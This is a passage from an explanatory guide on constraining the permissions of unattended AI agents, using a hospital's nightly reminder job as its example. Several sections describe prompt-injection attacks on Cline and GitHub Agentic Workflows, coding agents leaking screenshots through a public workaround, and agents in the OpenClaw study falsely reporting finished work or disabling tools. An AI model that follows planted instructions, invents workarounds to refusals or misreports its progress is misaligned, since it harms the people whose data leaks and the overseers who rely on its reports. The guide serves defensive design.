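agent with no user          C
```

The sign ∩ means whatever is in both sets. Suppose the hospital has a daytime assistant whose ceiling is reading and moving appointments. A ward clerk may read appointments but not move them, so the assistant can only read them when he uses it. The informatics analyst may read and move appointments and also edit letter templates. When she uses the assistant, it can read and move appointments but can't edit the templates.

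The reminder job has no *U*, so it gets all of *C*. If an administrator adds "cancel appointments" to both ceilings by mistake, the clerk's assistant still can't cancel anything, because the clerk isn't allowed to. But the reminder job can get a token that lets it cancel any appointment in the hospital, and only the code of its tools can prevent it from doing so.

A user's permissions also change without anyone thinking about the agent. WorkOS's product, which is in early access, recalculates the overlap each time an agent renews its token, so the assistant would soon lose any access the clerk lost. *C* stays the same until somebody edits it or it expires.

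### Deriving the ceiling from the tools

WorkOS recommends listing the agent's tools, finding the permission each one needs, and combining the results. It recommends removing any permission that no tool needs.

| Tool | What it does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| fetch-summaries | Finds and reads discharge summaries | `system/DocumentReference.rs` |
| find-appointments | Searches a patient's appointments | `system/Appointment.rs` |
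| file-draft | Adds a reminder to the work queue | `system/Task.c` |

Copying the outpatient nurses' role might let the job change appointments, read laboratory results and message patients, although it would be quicker, since chasing missing appointments is the nurses' work. WorkOS points out that roles are broad because people do many kinds of work, whereas an agent does one.

A ceiling that was right at first can also become too broad later. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more write access than it needs instead of redesigning the role. The same could easily happen to the reminder job if a manager asked it to book the missing appointments as well. In that case, the analyst should add a booking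 tool to the table, work out its permission and get the new ceiling approved. If the hospital later drops the tool, she should remove the permission too.

Microsoft also recommends limiting the job to a fixed list of tools. This is useful if the job gets its tools from an MCP server, whose operator might add new ones. The job should ignore any tool that isn't in its configuration record, even if the job's token would work with that tool.

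### Narrowing the ceiling to one department's records

The table limits the kinds of record the job can read, but not which records of each kind. WorkOS acknowledges the same gap in its own product, where a ceiling can allow an agent to read customer records but can't limit it to particular customers.

Suppose the hospital decides to start with the surgical department, which discharges about 35 of the 140 patients each day. The ceiling then becomes:

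```
read     yesterday's discharge summaries from surgery
read     appointments of the patients in those summaries
create   drafts in the outpatient queue
```

The records system is the best place to enforce the first line, if it can restrict the job's identity to one department's documents. That limit applies to every request made in the job's name, even if a tool is faulty or somebody steals the token. Microsoft gives similar advice for Azure, where an administrator can let an agent read one store of secrets instead of all of them.

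The second line is harder to enforce because the list of patients changes every night, and many records systems may have no way to express that rule. The tools can enforce it instead. The analyst can write fetch-summaries so that the model can't choose the date or department, and find-appointments so that it accepts only patients whose summaries the job fetched in the same run. If a pasted letter contains a request for a second patient's appointments, the tool will reject it unless that patient also left a surgical ward yesterday. In that case the request is within the ceiling, so the hospital has to rely on the nurse to notice something odd in the draft.

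Someone who steals the token can call the records system directly and bypass the tools' checks. The analyst should therefore enforce as much of the limit as possible in the records system, and use the tools for the rest.

Permissions that are too narrow can make the job miss patients it should cover. A patient might have surgery, spend a week on a rehabilitation ward and go home from there. If the hospital files the summary under rehabilitation, the job can't read it and the patient won't get a reminder. The nurse won't notice the omission because there is no draft to review, so the analyst should compare the job's list with the surgical department's list before the first live run.

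### Why a written instruction is not a ceiling

The analyst could instead add an instruction to the prompt, such as "read only summaries from the surgical department". This would probably work on most nights, and it is worth including because the records system would have fewer requests to refuse. But the instruction alone would not restrict the job's access if the model failed to follow it.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the instruction "always ask before deleting", which depends on the agent's cooperation, unlike a check in the software that carries out the deletion. Microsoft has taken the same position, with vice-president Nadim Abdo writing that controls on a model's access and actions "must sit outside the model" (quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*).

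A more capable model might stray less often, but the hospital would still need a real limit for the night when it did.

### Starting from no permissions

A limit on a job's permissions is easier to get right if the software allows nothing by default. Netresearch's *ADR-110* (2026) describes how the company switched to this default in nr-llm, an extension that connects the website-management system TYPO3 to language models. The document is an architecture decision record, a short document in which developers explain a design choice.

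Before the change, nr-llm trusted every service account with everything. A nightly job that only had to cancel stale agent runs could also have approved pending runs, read any conversation and used settings that administrators had restricted to other groups. The new design gives each service account a list of scopes and follows four rules:

- An account with no scopes can do nothing.
- No wildcard scope exists, so a developer has to name every permission.
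- Each scope matches one check that the software already makes. For example, `agent:cancel` lets an account cancel a run, but not read or approve one.
- When an account puts work in a queue, the software stores the account's scopes with it. The program that later picks up the work gets those scopes and no others.

The rule against wildcards would suit the hospital. HL7's scopes for health records allow the wildcard `system/*.rs`, which covers every type of record. An administrator might use it to get a test working, which would also give the job access to any type of record the hospital added later.

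The third rule exists because an administrator may withhold a scope that nothing checks and wrongly believe she has prevented something. No service account starts agent runs yet, so Netresearch has not created a scope for starting them. For now, permission to start a run depends on being able to sign in to the relevant page or use the server's command line. One of the five existing scopes, `conversation:access`, covers both reading and continuing a conversation, which Netresearch may separate later.

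The rule about queued work stops a job from gaining permissions while it waits, but the job may still keep permissions it should have lost. As Netresearch describes the design, if an administrator withdraws a scope on Saturday from a job queued on Friday, the stored copy still includes that scope. The program that picks up the work could use only the scopes that are in both the stored copy and the account's current list.

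Developers name the scopes in the program's code, and the design doesn't stop a careless developer from naming all five, so somebody else still has to approve the list. When Netresearch wrote the record, the extension had only one service account, for a command that cancels runs. The record describes a sensible design well, but it doesn't show how the design would work for fifty jobs.

### Outer limits set by an administrator

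An unattended job has lost the second limit that a user would have provided, but an administrator can put another in its place. AWS calls its version a permissions boundary. An administrator attaches it to the job's role, and the job can then do only what both the role and the boundary allow. If *G* is what the role grants and *B* is the boundary, the job gets:

```
G ∩ B
```

The boundary doesn't grant any permissions itself. If the reminder job ran on AWS, the analyst could maintain *G* and adjust it when a tool changed. A security administrator would maintain *B*, which might rule out psychiatric records, the creation of new accounts and anything that sends data outside the hospital. The boundary would block any permission the analyst granted by mistake, as long as that permission fell outside *B*.

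This works only if the analyst can't edit or remove the boundary. The hospital should also base *G* on what this job needs and *B* on what no job like this should ever do. If it copies one list into the other, the boundary has no effect when it is set, though it would still block later additions to *G*.

#### Permissions that Entra blocks for agents

Microsoft says many of Entra's most powerful permissions are designed for a careful human administrator, so it blocks agents from having them, for every customer. Even an administrator can't make an agent identity a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the directory, or give it `User.ReadWrite.All`, which controls every user account. An agent that runs without a user can have `User.Read.All`, for example to draw an organisation chart.

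Compass Security tested 1,041 permissions across 79 services and found that Entra blocked 97, or about 9%. Many of the rest may be harmless, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of safety, but some allow much the same damage as the blocked ones. For example, Entra blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which gives control over the organisation's registered applications, but allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which lets an agent add credentials to them. Compass Security classed as dangerous six of the allowed permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's directory and office services.

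The limits on administrative roles have a similar weakness. Microsoft states that agents can have only lower-privileged roles, such as reader roles, but its list of allowed roles includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and AI Administrator. The AI Administrator role lets its holder make every change Compass Security tried on a blueprint, including adding credentials. An agent with that role might therefore be able to act as other agents, although Compass Security didn't report testing this. Compass Security found no restrictions on the roles an agent could have in Azure.

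Microsoft says the list of blocked permissions will change, so some of these gaps may close. But the list protects the directory and doesn't reflect what is sensitive in a particular hospital. No software company can know in advance that the reminder job should read surgical summaries but not psychiatric ones.

#### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft announced a more precise approach, called Dynamic Permissions, on 19 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), an agent gets only the authority it needs for an approved task, and its permissions shrink or expire when the task changes or ends. *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, from the French technology site Clubic, adds that the agent starts with no standing permissions. It gives the example of an agent that analyses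 accounting documents, which doesn't need access to everything its user can open.

This would suit the reminder job because it needs access for less than an hour a day. But both articles describe the upper limit as the user's authority, and neither explains what the limit would be when there is no user. WorkOS likewise treats the announcement as an example of *U* ∩ *C*, the rule for an agent that acts for a person.

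It is therefore unclear whether Dynamic Permissions will cover a job that runs at 02:00. Microsoft could reasonably treat the approved configuration as the task and the administrator's policy as the limit. Until Microsoft documents such a design, the hospital should assume that the only limits on the reminder job are those its own administrators set.

### A nightly credential with production powers

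A job with its own credential may still be able to do far more than its name suggests. Cline, an AI coding agent, had separate processes for its nightly test versions and its production releases. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

Shortly before, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described a weakness in how Cline handled bug reports. Anyone could submit a report, and an AI agent sorted new ones automatically. An attacker could take control of that agent by planting an instruction in a report, then interfere with the nightly release process and steal its credentials.

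Cline's nightly credentials were no weaker than its production ones. The marketplaces for its editor extension tied each credential to the publisher, not to a particular extension, so a credential meant for nightly versions could also publish to ordinary users. The command-line tool's nightly and production versions shared a package, so its nightly credential could publish production versions too.

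The hospital can check for excess access before the first run by using the job's credential to try actions the job shouldn't be allowed to take. On a test copy of the records system, the analyst should try to read a psychiatric summary, change an appointment and write to another department's queue. Each request should fail. Most tests check that a job can do its work, and a job with far too much access will pass them.

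### Letting software choose the permissions

Working out a job's permission ceiling by hand is manageable for one job, but a hospital with hundreds of different tasks might want software to do it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan tested whether a small language model could predict which permissions a task needed from its description.

Noyan used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and kept the other 100 for testing. High-risk permissions counted for three points, medium-risk two and low-risk one, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

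A role ceiling, which gave every task in a department the same permissions, removed 27.9% of that exposure. The model's predictions removed 84.2% on their own and 84.4% when combined with the ceiling. The extra 0.2 points came from two tasks for which the ceiling had removed a permission that the task needed. The measure counts any removal as a success, even a harmful one, so the number of tasks that could still work is just as important.

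The system fell short by that test. Of the 100 test tasks, 23 lost at least one permission they needed (21 with the model alone). Noyan had decided in advance that the system shouldn't be used to block permissions unless fewer than 10% of tasks lost a permission they needed. No setting met both this limit and the separate one for precision. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest on lost permissions, at 10%, but at a setting that also granted many permissions the tasks didn't need.

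The improvement is as large as it is partly because Noyan measured it against an agent with every permission and the departments' role ceilings were generous. The engineering department's ceiling, for example, still allowed 26 of the 31 points. The result is evidence against copying a department's role, but a ceiling an analyst has derived from three tools is already much narrower. Noyan also used only legitimate tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker wrote the task description.

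#### Why a missing permission costs more at night

During the day, an assistant that lacks a permission can ask its user for it, which takes the user half a minute. A job running at 02:00 has nobody to ask, so it can lose the whole night's work because of a missing permission.

The job may also keep running and produce wrong drafts. If it can't read appointments, find-appointments will return an error for every patient. A model that treated this error as "no appointment found" might draft a reminder for everyone, including patients who had already booked. The nurse would notice that, but she might not notice a dozen wrong drafts among the correct ones if the job lost access to just one clinic's appointments.

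The reminder job has an advantage here because its description doesn't change from night to night. Noyan's model is a fixed file that its user controls, so it should give the same answer every night. The analyst could therefore run the prediction once, when she sets up the job, and correct the list before anyone approves it. The model would then be a drafting aid, and correcting its errors would take her a few minutes.

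This wouldn't work for a job that takes a different task from a queue each night. A fresh prediction for each task would carry the full risk of error, and a task's author could influence the result. For those jobs, it seems safer to define a few task types in advance, each with a ceiling that a person has checked.

#### MiniScope and Progent

Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that limit an agent at different points. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the plan an agent proposes. It also makes the requests to outside services itself, so the agent never has a reusable credential. Progent checks each tool call, including the inputs the agent supplies, against a set of rules, and requires approval before the rules can allow anything more.

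For the reminder job, MiniScope would turn the plan "read summaries, search appointments, file drafts" into three permissions, much like those in the table above. How precise these are depends on which permissions the records system offers. If it only allows reading all appointments or none, MiniScope will have to select all of them. The program should also finalise the plan before the model reads any summaries. Otherwise, a letter pasted into a summary could influence the plan and therefore the permissions.

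Progent can set limits that the records system's permissions can't express. For example, a rule could refuse any call to file-draft that names a queue other than the outpatient one. A rule that allowed only tonight's patients would need a new list every night, and the hospital's program, not the model, should have the authority to update it. Progent also has an approval step for requests for more access, but at 02:00 nobody is there to approve them, so they can only wait or fail.

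The two systems are compatible, because one selects the permissions and the other checks how the agent uses them. If the hospital could build only one, a check on each call would probably be more useful for this job, because the analyst can select three permissions by hand but can't watch every call.

### Jobs that start other agents

Suppose the reminder job passes some drafts to a second agent, which translates them for patients who don't read English. The translation agent needs permissions too. Sharing the reminder job's token with it would be easy, but would also let it read discharge summaries, when it needs only the text of each draft.

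In Muruaga's design, software outside the model calculates a new agent's permissions from two lists: what the agent that started it may do, and what the new agent's own role allows. The new agent gets only the resources, actions and classes of data that appear in both. Forbidden combinations work the other way, so a combination that either list forbids stays forbidden. For example:

```
Reminder job        read summaries, read appointments,
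                    create drafts
Translator's role   read summaries, create drafts,
                    use an outside translation service
Result              read summaries, create drafts
```

The translator can't use the outside service because the reminder job can't, and it can't read appointments because its own role doesn't include them. If the translator started a third agent, the same calculation would apply, so no agent in the chain could have more access than the one before it.

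But the translator can still read summaries, because both lists allow it. Taking the overlap stops permissions from growing, but it can leave the new agent with permissions it doesn't need. The hospital should give the translator its own role for this job, with permission only to create drafts.

Muruaga's proof that the potential damage can't grow along the chain also depends on the agents sharing usage limits. If the reminder job may open only a certain number of records, any records the translator opens must count towards the same total. Otherwise, a job could exceed its limit by starting more agents.

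Forbidding combinations of actions matters when several agents divide the work, because together they could leak a patient's record while each stays within its own permissions. For example, one agent might read summaries and another might send messages outside the hospital. Muruaga's system keeps a history of the whole session, so it can refuse to send a message if another agent has already read a summary.

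Muruaga tested this by assuming that an attack had already succeeded and inserting the attacker's request after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, the success rate of data thefts fell from 75–100% to zero. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. The protection covers only combinations that someone has thought to forbid.

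Ordinary access tokens don't do this narrowing by themselves. Muruaga points out that the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens can record a chain of agents without reducing what each one may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, and that a chain of agents may need several nested tokens. In some newer designs, an agent can restrict a token's permissions before passing it on, but can't expand them. Zhou and Zhang note that the cryptography prevents the permissions from growing, but a model may still choose the original permissions badly.

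Both designs for chains of agents assume a person at the start. Muruaga's chain begins with a human who sets the task, and Ibrahim and Li require agents to act only with a user's delegation. With no user present, the reminder job has to begin the chain with its own service identity. Muruaga's calculation should still work, because it only compares each agent with the one before it. But the first set of permissions is then the upper limit for the whole job, so any excess in *C* can pass to every later agent.

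The narrowing also fails if the second agent uses its own service identity instead. Suppose the reminder job asks the pharmacy's agent what a patient is taking. The pharmacy's agent looks up the prescriptions under its own identity, with its full permissions, and replies. The records system receives a valid request from the pharmacy, and the reminder job obtains data that nobody allowed it to read. To prevent this, the pharmacy's agent would have to apply the reminder job's limits as well as its own whenever it answered that job. If it can't, the hospital shouldn't give the reminder job a tool for contacting it.

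## Limits during a run, and what happens when the job needs more

The permission ceiling limits which actions the reminder job can take, but not how often, when or in what combination it takes them. For example, the job is allowed to add drafts to the outpatient queue. If a fault makes it add 3,000 in one night, the records system will accept them all because each one is permitted, and the nurse won't be able to find the 25 she needs in the morning.

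A job can also take a permitted action at the wrong time. Suppose it looks up appointments at 02:10, loses its network connection, and files its drafts at 09:30 when the connection returns. Patients have been ringing the booking office since 08:00, so some of the drafts are reminders to book for people who already have an appointment.

Harmful combinations of actions are harder to spot because each step looks ordinary. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that developers had asked to prove that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, but the agents worked from a command line, so some put the screenshots in public repositories, where reviewers and everyone else could see them. Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from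 over 300 organisations, including customers' billing records. An agent that is allowed to take a screenshot, create a repository and upload a file can leak images this way without exceeding its permissions.

The method also spread at one software vendor, where more than a dozen agents saved it as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

### Five limits for one night

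A run limit is a maximum that software outside the model counts and enforces while the job works. The reminder job could have five:

| | Usual night | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' records opened | 140 | 200 |
| Drafts requested | 25 | 50 |
| Running time | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Spending on the model | £4 | £10 |
| Network destinations | 5 | The same 5 |

The five destinations are the authorisation server, the records system, the appointment system, the work queue and the model's provider. The analyst can take the other usual figures from a few weeks of test runs, then set each limit a little above the figure for the busiest night. If she sets the limits too close to the average, the job will stop after every long weekend.

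Each limit guards against a different fault. The limit on records would stop a job that had started reading through old admissions. The spending limit would stop a model that reread the same summary for hours, even if it opened no new records and filed no drafts. The list of allowed destinations matters most if someone plants an instruction to send data out of the hospital, because even one successful message could do too much harm.

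Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents* recommends similar caps on how many items a run may change, how many runs may happen at once and how long a run may last. It leaves the figures to the customer, which is sensible, because 50 changes might be normal for one job and disastrous for another. Glean also recommends capping how much an agent retrieves and setting alerts for unexpected bursts of changes. With an alert at 35 drafts, the analyst would know that something had changed before the job reached 50 and stopped.

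Some systems count the model's work instead of its effects. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps an AI agent running for weeks and divides its work among specialist agents. By default, the planning agent gets five turns with the model, the coding agent gets ten, and agents can delegate work through at most three levels. These limits prevent endless loops, but turns are a poor measure of harm because a model can request several actions in one reply. The hospital cares about records and drafts, so it should count those directly.

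Springdrift also applies stricter checks when nobody is present. If its operator is at the keyboard, only fixed rules check a finished reply, because the operator will read it. In a scheduled run, a language model also scores the reply, and formal rules are used to evaluate the result. Brady reports on a single deployment with one operator over 23 days and calls the evidence anecdotal.

During that deployment, the software handled 714 model timeouts and several crashes of specialist agents without anyone's help, in part by restarting whatever had crashed. Automatic restarts are useful at 02:00, but they can let a job exceed its run limit. If the reminder job's program counts drafts only in memory, a restart sets the count back to zero and allows another 50. The program should store the count somewhere that survives a restart and apply the limit to the whole night.

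### A run that reaches its limit

Suppose an update has slowed the work queue. The queue saves each draft, but file-draft, the tool that sends drafts, times out before the confirmation arrives. The tool reports a failure, so the model calls it again with the same draft. The model tries four times for each patient before it moves on.

```
02:11:08  file-draft  patient 1    request 1    timed out
02:11:38  file-draft  patient 1    request 2    timed out
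02:12:08  file-draft  patient 1    request 3    timed out
  ...
02:35:38  file-draft  patient 13   request 50   timed out
02:36:08  file-draft  patient 13   request 51   refused: draft limit
02:36:08  run stopped; 68 patients not checked
```

The limit works here only because the program counts requests. If it counted confirmed drafts, the total would have stayed at zero all night.

After the refusal, the program should stop the whole run, discard its access token and not restart by itself. A separate monitoring program with its own identity should notify the outpatient department, because the job can't send email and the queue it would normally write to has failed. The monitoring program should also send a notice if the job never reports a result.

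In the morning the nurse finds 50 drafts for 13 patients and a notice that the job didn't check another 68 patients. She deletes the duplicates, and the analyst reruns the job for those 68 once the queue is working. This is a nuisance, but the hospital knows which patients it still has to check.

A limit of one draft per patient would have caught the fault at 02:11:38 instead of 25 minutes later. The analyst should add it, and keep the limit of 50 for faults she hasn't predicted. Neither limit would catch a planted instruction that produces one misleading draft, because one draft is within both.

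### Whether an agent will stop itself

Shapira and colleagues give some reason not to count on the model to notice repeated failed requests and give up, though that would be simpler. Their OpenClaw study included six named agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran around the clock with email, chat and file storage, and could run commands on their own machines.

The eleven cases in the study include loops of repeated actions, uncontrolled use of computing resources, and conditions that stopped a service from working. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it hadn't. Shapira and colleagues place the agents at L2 on a scale of autonomy that runs from L0 to L5. At L2, an agent can carry out parts of a task alone but can't reliably recognise when the task is beyond it and hand over to a person.

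The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often. Its participants were looking for weaknesses, and a single success was enough to count as a case. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, whereas the reminder job's tools are restricted. The study is also weaker evidence about scheduled work than its set-up suggests, because people started most of the agents' actions and the scheduling features often failed. Newer models may do better, but if an agent can wrongly report that it has finished, the hospital needs a count that doesn't come from the agent.

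### Holding back changes until the agent has finished

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a recurring task, such as sorting bug reports or updating documentation, in plain English and have an AI agent carry it out inside GitHub Actions. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the tool left public preview on 28 October 2026. The agent proposes changes, and separate software makes them.

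GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the stages. The agent runs in an isolated container with a firewall between it and the internet. It can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. When it wants to post a comment or propose a code change, it places the request in a buffer, and nothing happens to the repository yet. Once the agent has exited, fixed checks go through the buffer:

1. They remove any type of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed.
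2. They enforce a maximum number of each type, such as three pull requests in a run.
3. They look for unwanted content, such as web addresses and secrets, and remove it.

Only changes that pass all the checks reach GitHub. The agent never holds the passwords for its tools or for the model it uses, because separate programs add them to its requests. GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

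GitHub gives several reasons for keeping the agent read-only by default, including a clearer audit trail and a place to put an approval step. The drawback is that each run needs one extra job.

The reminder job could work the same way. The model would place its drafts in a buffer, and after it finished, ordinary code would check that there were no more than 50, with only one per patient, and that every patient had left hospital the day before. The slow queue would have caused much less trouble, because the model would never have contacted it. The code that files drafts could give each one a fixed number, so that the queue could detect and ignore repeats. But a crash at 02:35 could lose the whole night's drafts, so the program should save the buffer as it goes.

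### The 2026 disclosure

A few months after GitHub published this design, the security firm Noma Labs showed that a workflow could still disclose private material. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a workflow that read issues (public reports and requests) in a public repository, replied with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's private repositories. The researchers planted instructions in an issue, and the agent copied text from a private repository into its public reply. They needed no account in the organisation.

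Separating reading from writing didn't prevent this because the attack needed no extra permissions. The agent was allowed to read the private repository, and posting a comment was its job. The checks GitHub described in March limit the type and number of changes and remove secrets and links, but a paragraph from a private document may contain neither. Catching it would require a check based on where the text came from and who could read it once posted. In March, GitHub was still planning controls that distinguish public from private repositories.

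Accounts of GitHub's response differ. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* (Noma's name for the flaw) reported in July that GitHub hadn't answered The Register's questions or added Noma's suggested warning to its documentation. The news site Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation but issued no security advisory or public statement. Both could be right if the update came after The Next Web's report.

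Noma's researchers say that no change to the code can fix the flaw. That is a fair claim about prompt injection, but the workflow's owner could have prevented this disclosure. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow can't read other repositories unless somebody adds a personal access token that covers them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* also describes a setting that restricts an agent to public repositories, which would suit a workflow that answers the public.

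The reminder job has the same two features, since it reads confidential summaries and writes to a queue that other staff can open. A private work queue is much safer than a public web page, but the hospital could reduce the risk further by letting the model choose only the patient, the clinic and the date by which the patient should be seen. Ordinary code would then insert these into a fixed reminder. The wording would be somewhat less flexible, but a planted instruction would have very little room to make the model copy anything into the queue.

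### When the job lacks a permission

Sometimes a run can't do something it legitimately needs to do. Suppose the hospital opens a day-surgery unit with its own appointment book, and nobody gives the reminder job access to it. At 02:14 the job requests a patient's appointments from that book, and the system denies the request.

The program could stop the run, which is the easiest outcome to understand, but then every other patient would miss a reminder because of one new unit.

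The job could also carry on without the unit and report what it left out. Snowflake, a cloud data company, lets customers choose between these two options. Its *Access control and authentication* says that under the default setting, `accept`, agents continue with the tools they can access and report the rest as warnings. With `reject` or `legacy`, the run fails instead.

The default suits a person who reads the reply and sees the warning. At 02:14, the warning helps only if the program passes it on to somebody. Some missing permissions produce no warning. If an agent borrows a set of tools from a second agent that it has no permission to use, Snowflake silently skips the whole set. These permissions depend on the role the request runs with. A request that doesn't name a role uses the account's default, which can change without anyone editing the job, so a scheduled program should always name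 the role it needs.

The analyst should decide in advance whether the reminder job should fail or continue without each tool, rather than use one setting for all of them. The run should fail without find-appointments, because every draft would be a guess, but it can still help most patients if one clinic's appointment book is unavailable. The program should then list the patients it couldn't check, because a general warning that "some data was unavailable" would leave the nurse to work out who they were.

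A third option is to queue the refused action for someone to review later. This works well if the action can wait, but the program should recheck the facts before carrying it out. A patient who had no appointment at 02:14 may have booked one by the time a manager approves the request at 10:00.

#### Borrowing an administrator's permission

A fourth option is for the agent to ask to use a person's permissions temporarily. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in systems on Azure, can do this when the managed identity it normally works under lacks a permission. If customers give the agent only the "Reader" level, it will need somebody's permissions for most repairs.

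The agent shows the command that failed and asks to run it again with an administrator's credentials. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can agree, and they must use a work or school account. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, one agreement covers every operation in the task, so the administrator may be agreeing to more than the command shown. The agent can't reuse the agreement for other tasks.

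Microsoft applies this procedure to scheduled runs and autonomous operations as well as to conversations. In its guide's example, an agent responding to an incident alone finds it has read-only access and requests an administrator's authorisation. The guide specifies neither a deadline for the reply nor a default if no reply arrives. Before relying on the agent for overnight repairs, a customer should therefore test what happens when a scheduled run lacks a permission and nobody answers the request.

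At every level, the agent can acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole Azure subscription, so even the "Reader" level isn't entirely read-only. The agent could therefore close a genuine alert overnight without borrowing a permission.

For the reminder job, borrowing would bring back the problems of running on a person's account. It would be better to leave the unit out tonight and have the health records manager approve a permanent, narrow permission tomorrow.

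#### Finding another way round

An agent that is refused may also try a workaround. The coding agents that published screenshots had no upload feature and found a substitute that happened to be public. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that had no tool for deleting an email. To keep a secret, it disabled its email program without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

A clear error message can reduce this. The tool could return "not permitted; record this patient and continue", which is more useful to a model than a bare failure. But the message can't enforce the limit, so the ceiling still has to rule out the harmful substitutes.

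### Asking a person while the job runs

Approval can also come from somebody who isn't at the computer. CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) is an OpenID Foundation standard for asking a person on another device, usually a phone. The exchange has three steps:

1. The program sends the sign-in service a request that identifies the person and the scopes it wants. It can include a short message for the person to read.
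2. The service returns a request number and an expiry time, and sends a prompt to the person's phone.
3. The program checks back at intervals or waits for a notification. If the person agrees, it receives a token. If the person refuses or the time runs out, it receives an error.

Suppose that at 02:14 the reminder job asks the health records manager for access to the day-surgery appointments. He is asleep, so the request expires and the program still has no access. CIBA gives the program a standard way to ask, but the hospital still has to decide what the program does when nobody answers. For this job, it should leave the patient on the list for the morning.

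If he wakes up, he has to judge the request from a line or two of text. The program, not the model, should write that text from the actual request. The token he approves also represents him, so with CIBA alone the job still acts with a person's permission. To avoid that, the hospital could record his answer as a decision and have the authorisation server grant the extra access to the job's own identity.

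*AI Identity* argues that consent through CIBA can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. It offers no measurements, and the objection doesn't hold for one job that asks once a month. But fifty jobs that each asked twice a night would send the person on call a hundred prompts.

By default, OpenAI's workspace agents ask before making changes. For some apps, the builder can instead choose "Never ask" or a custom setting that requires approval only for particular actions. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain what a scheduled run does when it reaches an action that needs approval. If a nightly job keeps stalling at that point, its builder may be tempted to choose "Never ask" for everything.

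She can reduce the risk by adding a constraint, such as allowing email only to addresses at one domain. She describes the constraint in ordinary language and reviews the rule that OpenAI's software generates from it. Constraints apply to what an agent asks an app to do, not to what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a rule can block searches for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return an email that contains it. An unattended job is safer with "Never ask" set for one low-risk action with a fixed destination than for the whole app.

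### Approving a whole run in advance

If nobody will be awake to approve each action, a person can approve the boundaries of the work before it starts. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested this in a chemistry laboratory in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Their agent studied 28 small samples, each from a reaction run under slightly different conditions, to find out which conditions produced the most dye. It chose a sample to inject into a measuring instrument, interpreted the result, and then chose the next one.

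Before the work began, a researcher approved the objective, how the agent would measure success, the instrument method, the size and number of injections, and the samples it could use. The researcher then separately switched on the agent's ability to act. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

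The agent had no direct route to the instrument. Other software checked every request, and refused or postponed 12 requests in a campaign with 465 tool calls:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher hadn't yet enabled the agent | 1 |
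| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

None of these looks malicious. The first two rows show the same kind of fault as the reminder job's duplicate drafts, and a similar check would have stopped those at the second request. When the agent found that it wasn't yet enabled, it posted its request in the project's shared workspace, where the researcher dealt with it, which is a good example of queueing an action.

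The agent never used an unapproved method or exceeded its limit on injections, which is reassuring about the agent. But none of the 12 refusals concerned the method or the limit, so the campaign provides little evidence of how well those two checks would work against an agent that tried to get past them.

In the most awkward failure, the researcher approved a limit of 20 injections, then decided about 20 minutes later to measure every sample and wanted a limit of 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it never needed the increase. But people will change their minds about limits, and if the procedure doesn't allow for that, they will work around it. The hospital should make it easy to ask the same approver for a higher draft limit before a busy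 weekend.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so Liu and colleagues can't say how well it works on the real instrument. They also point out that their checks don't assess whether an experiment is dangerous, so the value of an advance approval depends on how well the approver understands what it allows.

A limit can also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored measurements and gave the agent different numbers of injections. With tighter limits, it chose the most promising samples first and typically measured the best one at about its seventh injection. In the only run with enough injections for all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at the 21st.

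That sort of prioritising is useful in the laboratory but could do harm in the hospital. If the reminder job's prompt mentions a limit of 50 drafts, the model might leave out patients who seem less urgent to stay below it. The program can enforce the limit without showing it to the model, and a person can decide what to do on a night when 60 patients need reminders.

### Waiting, clicking "yes" and acting alone

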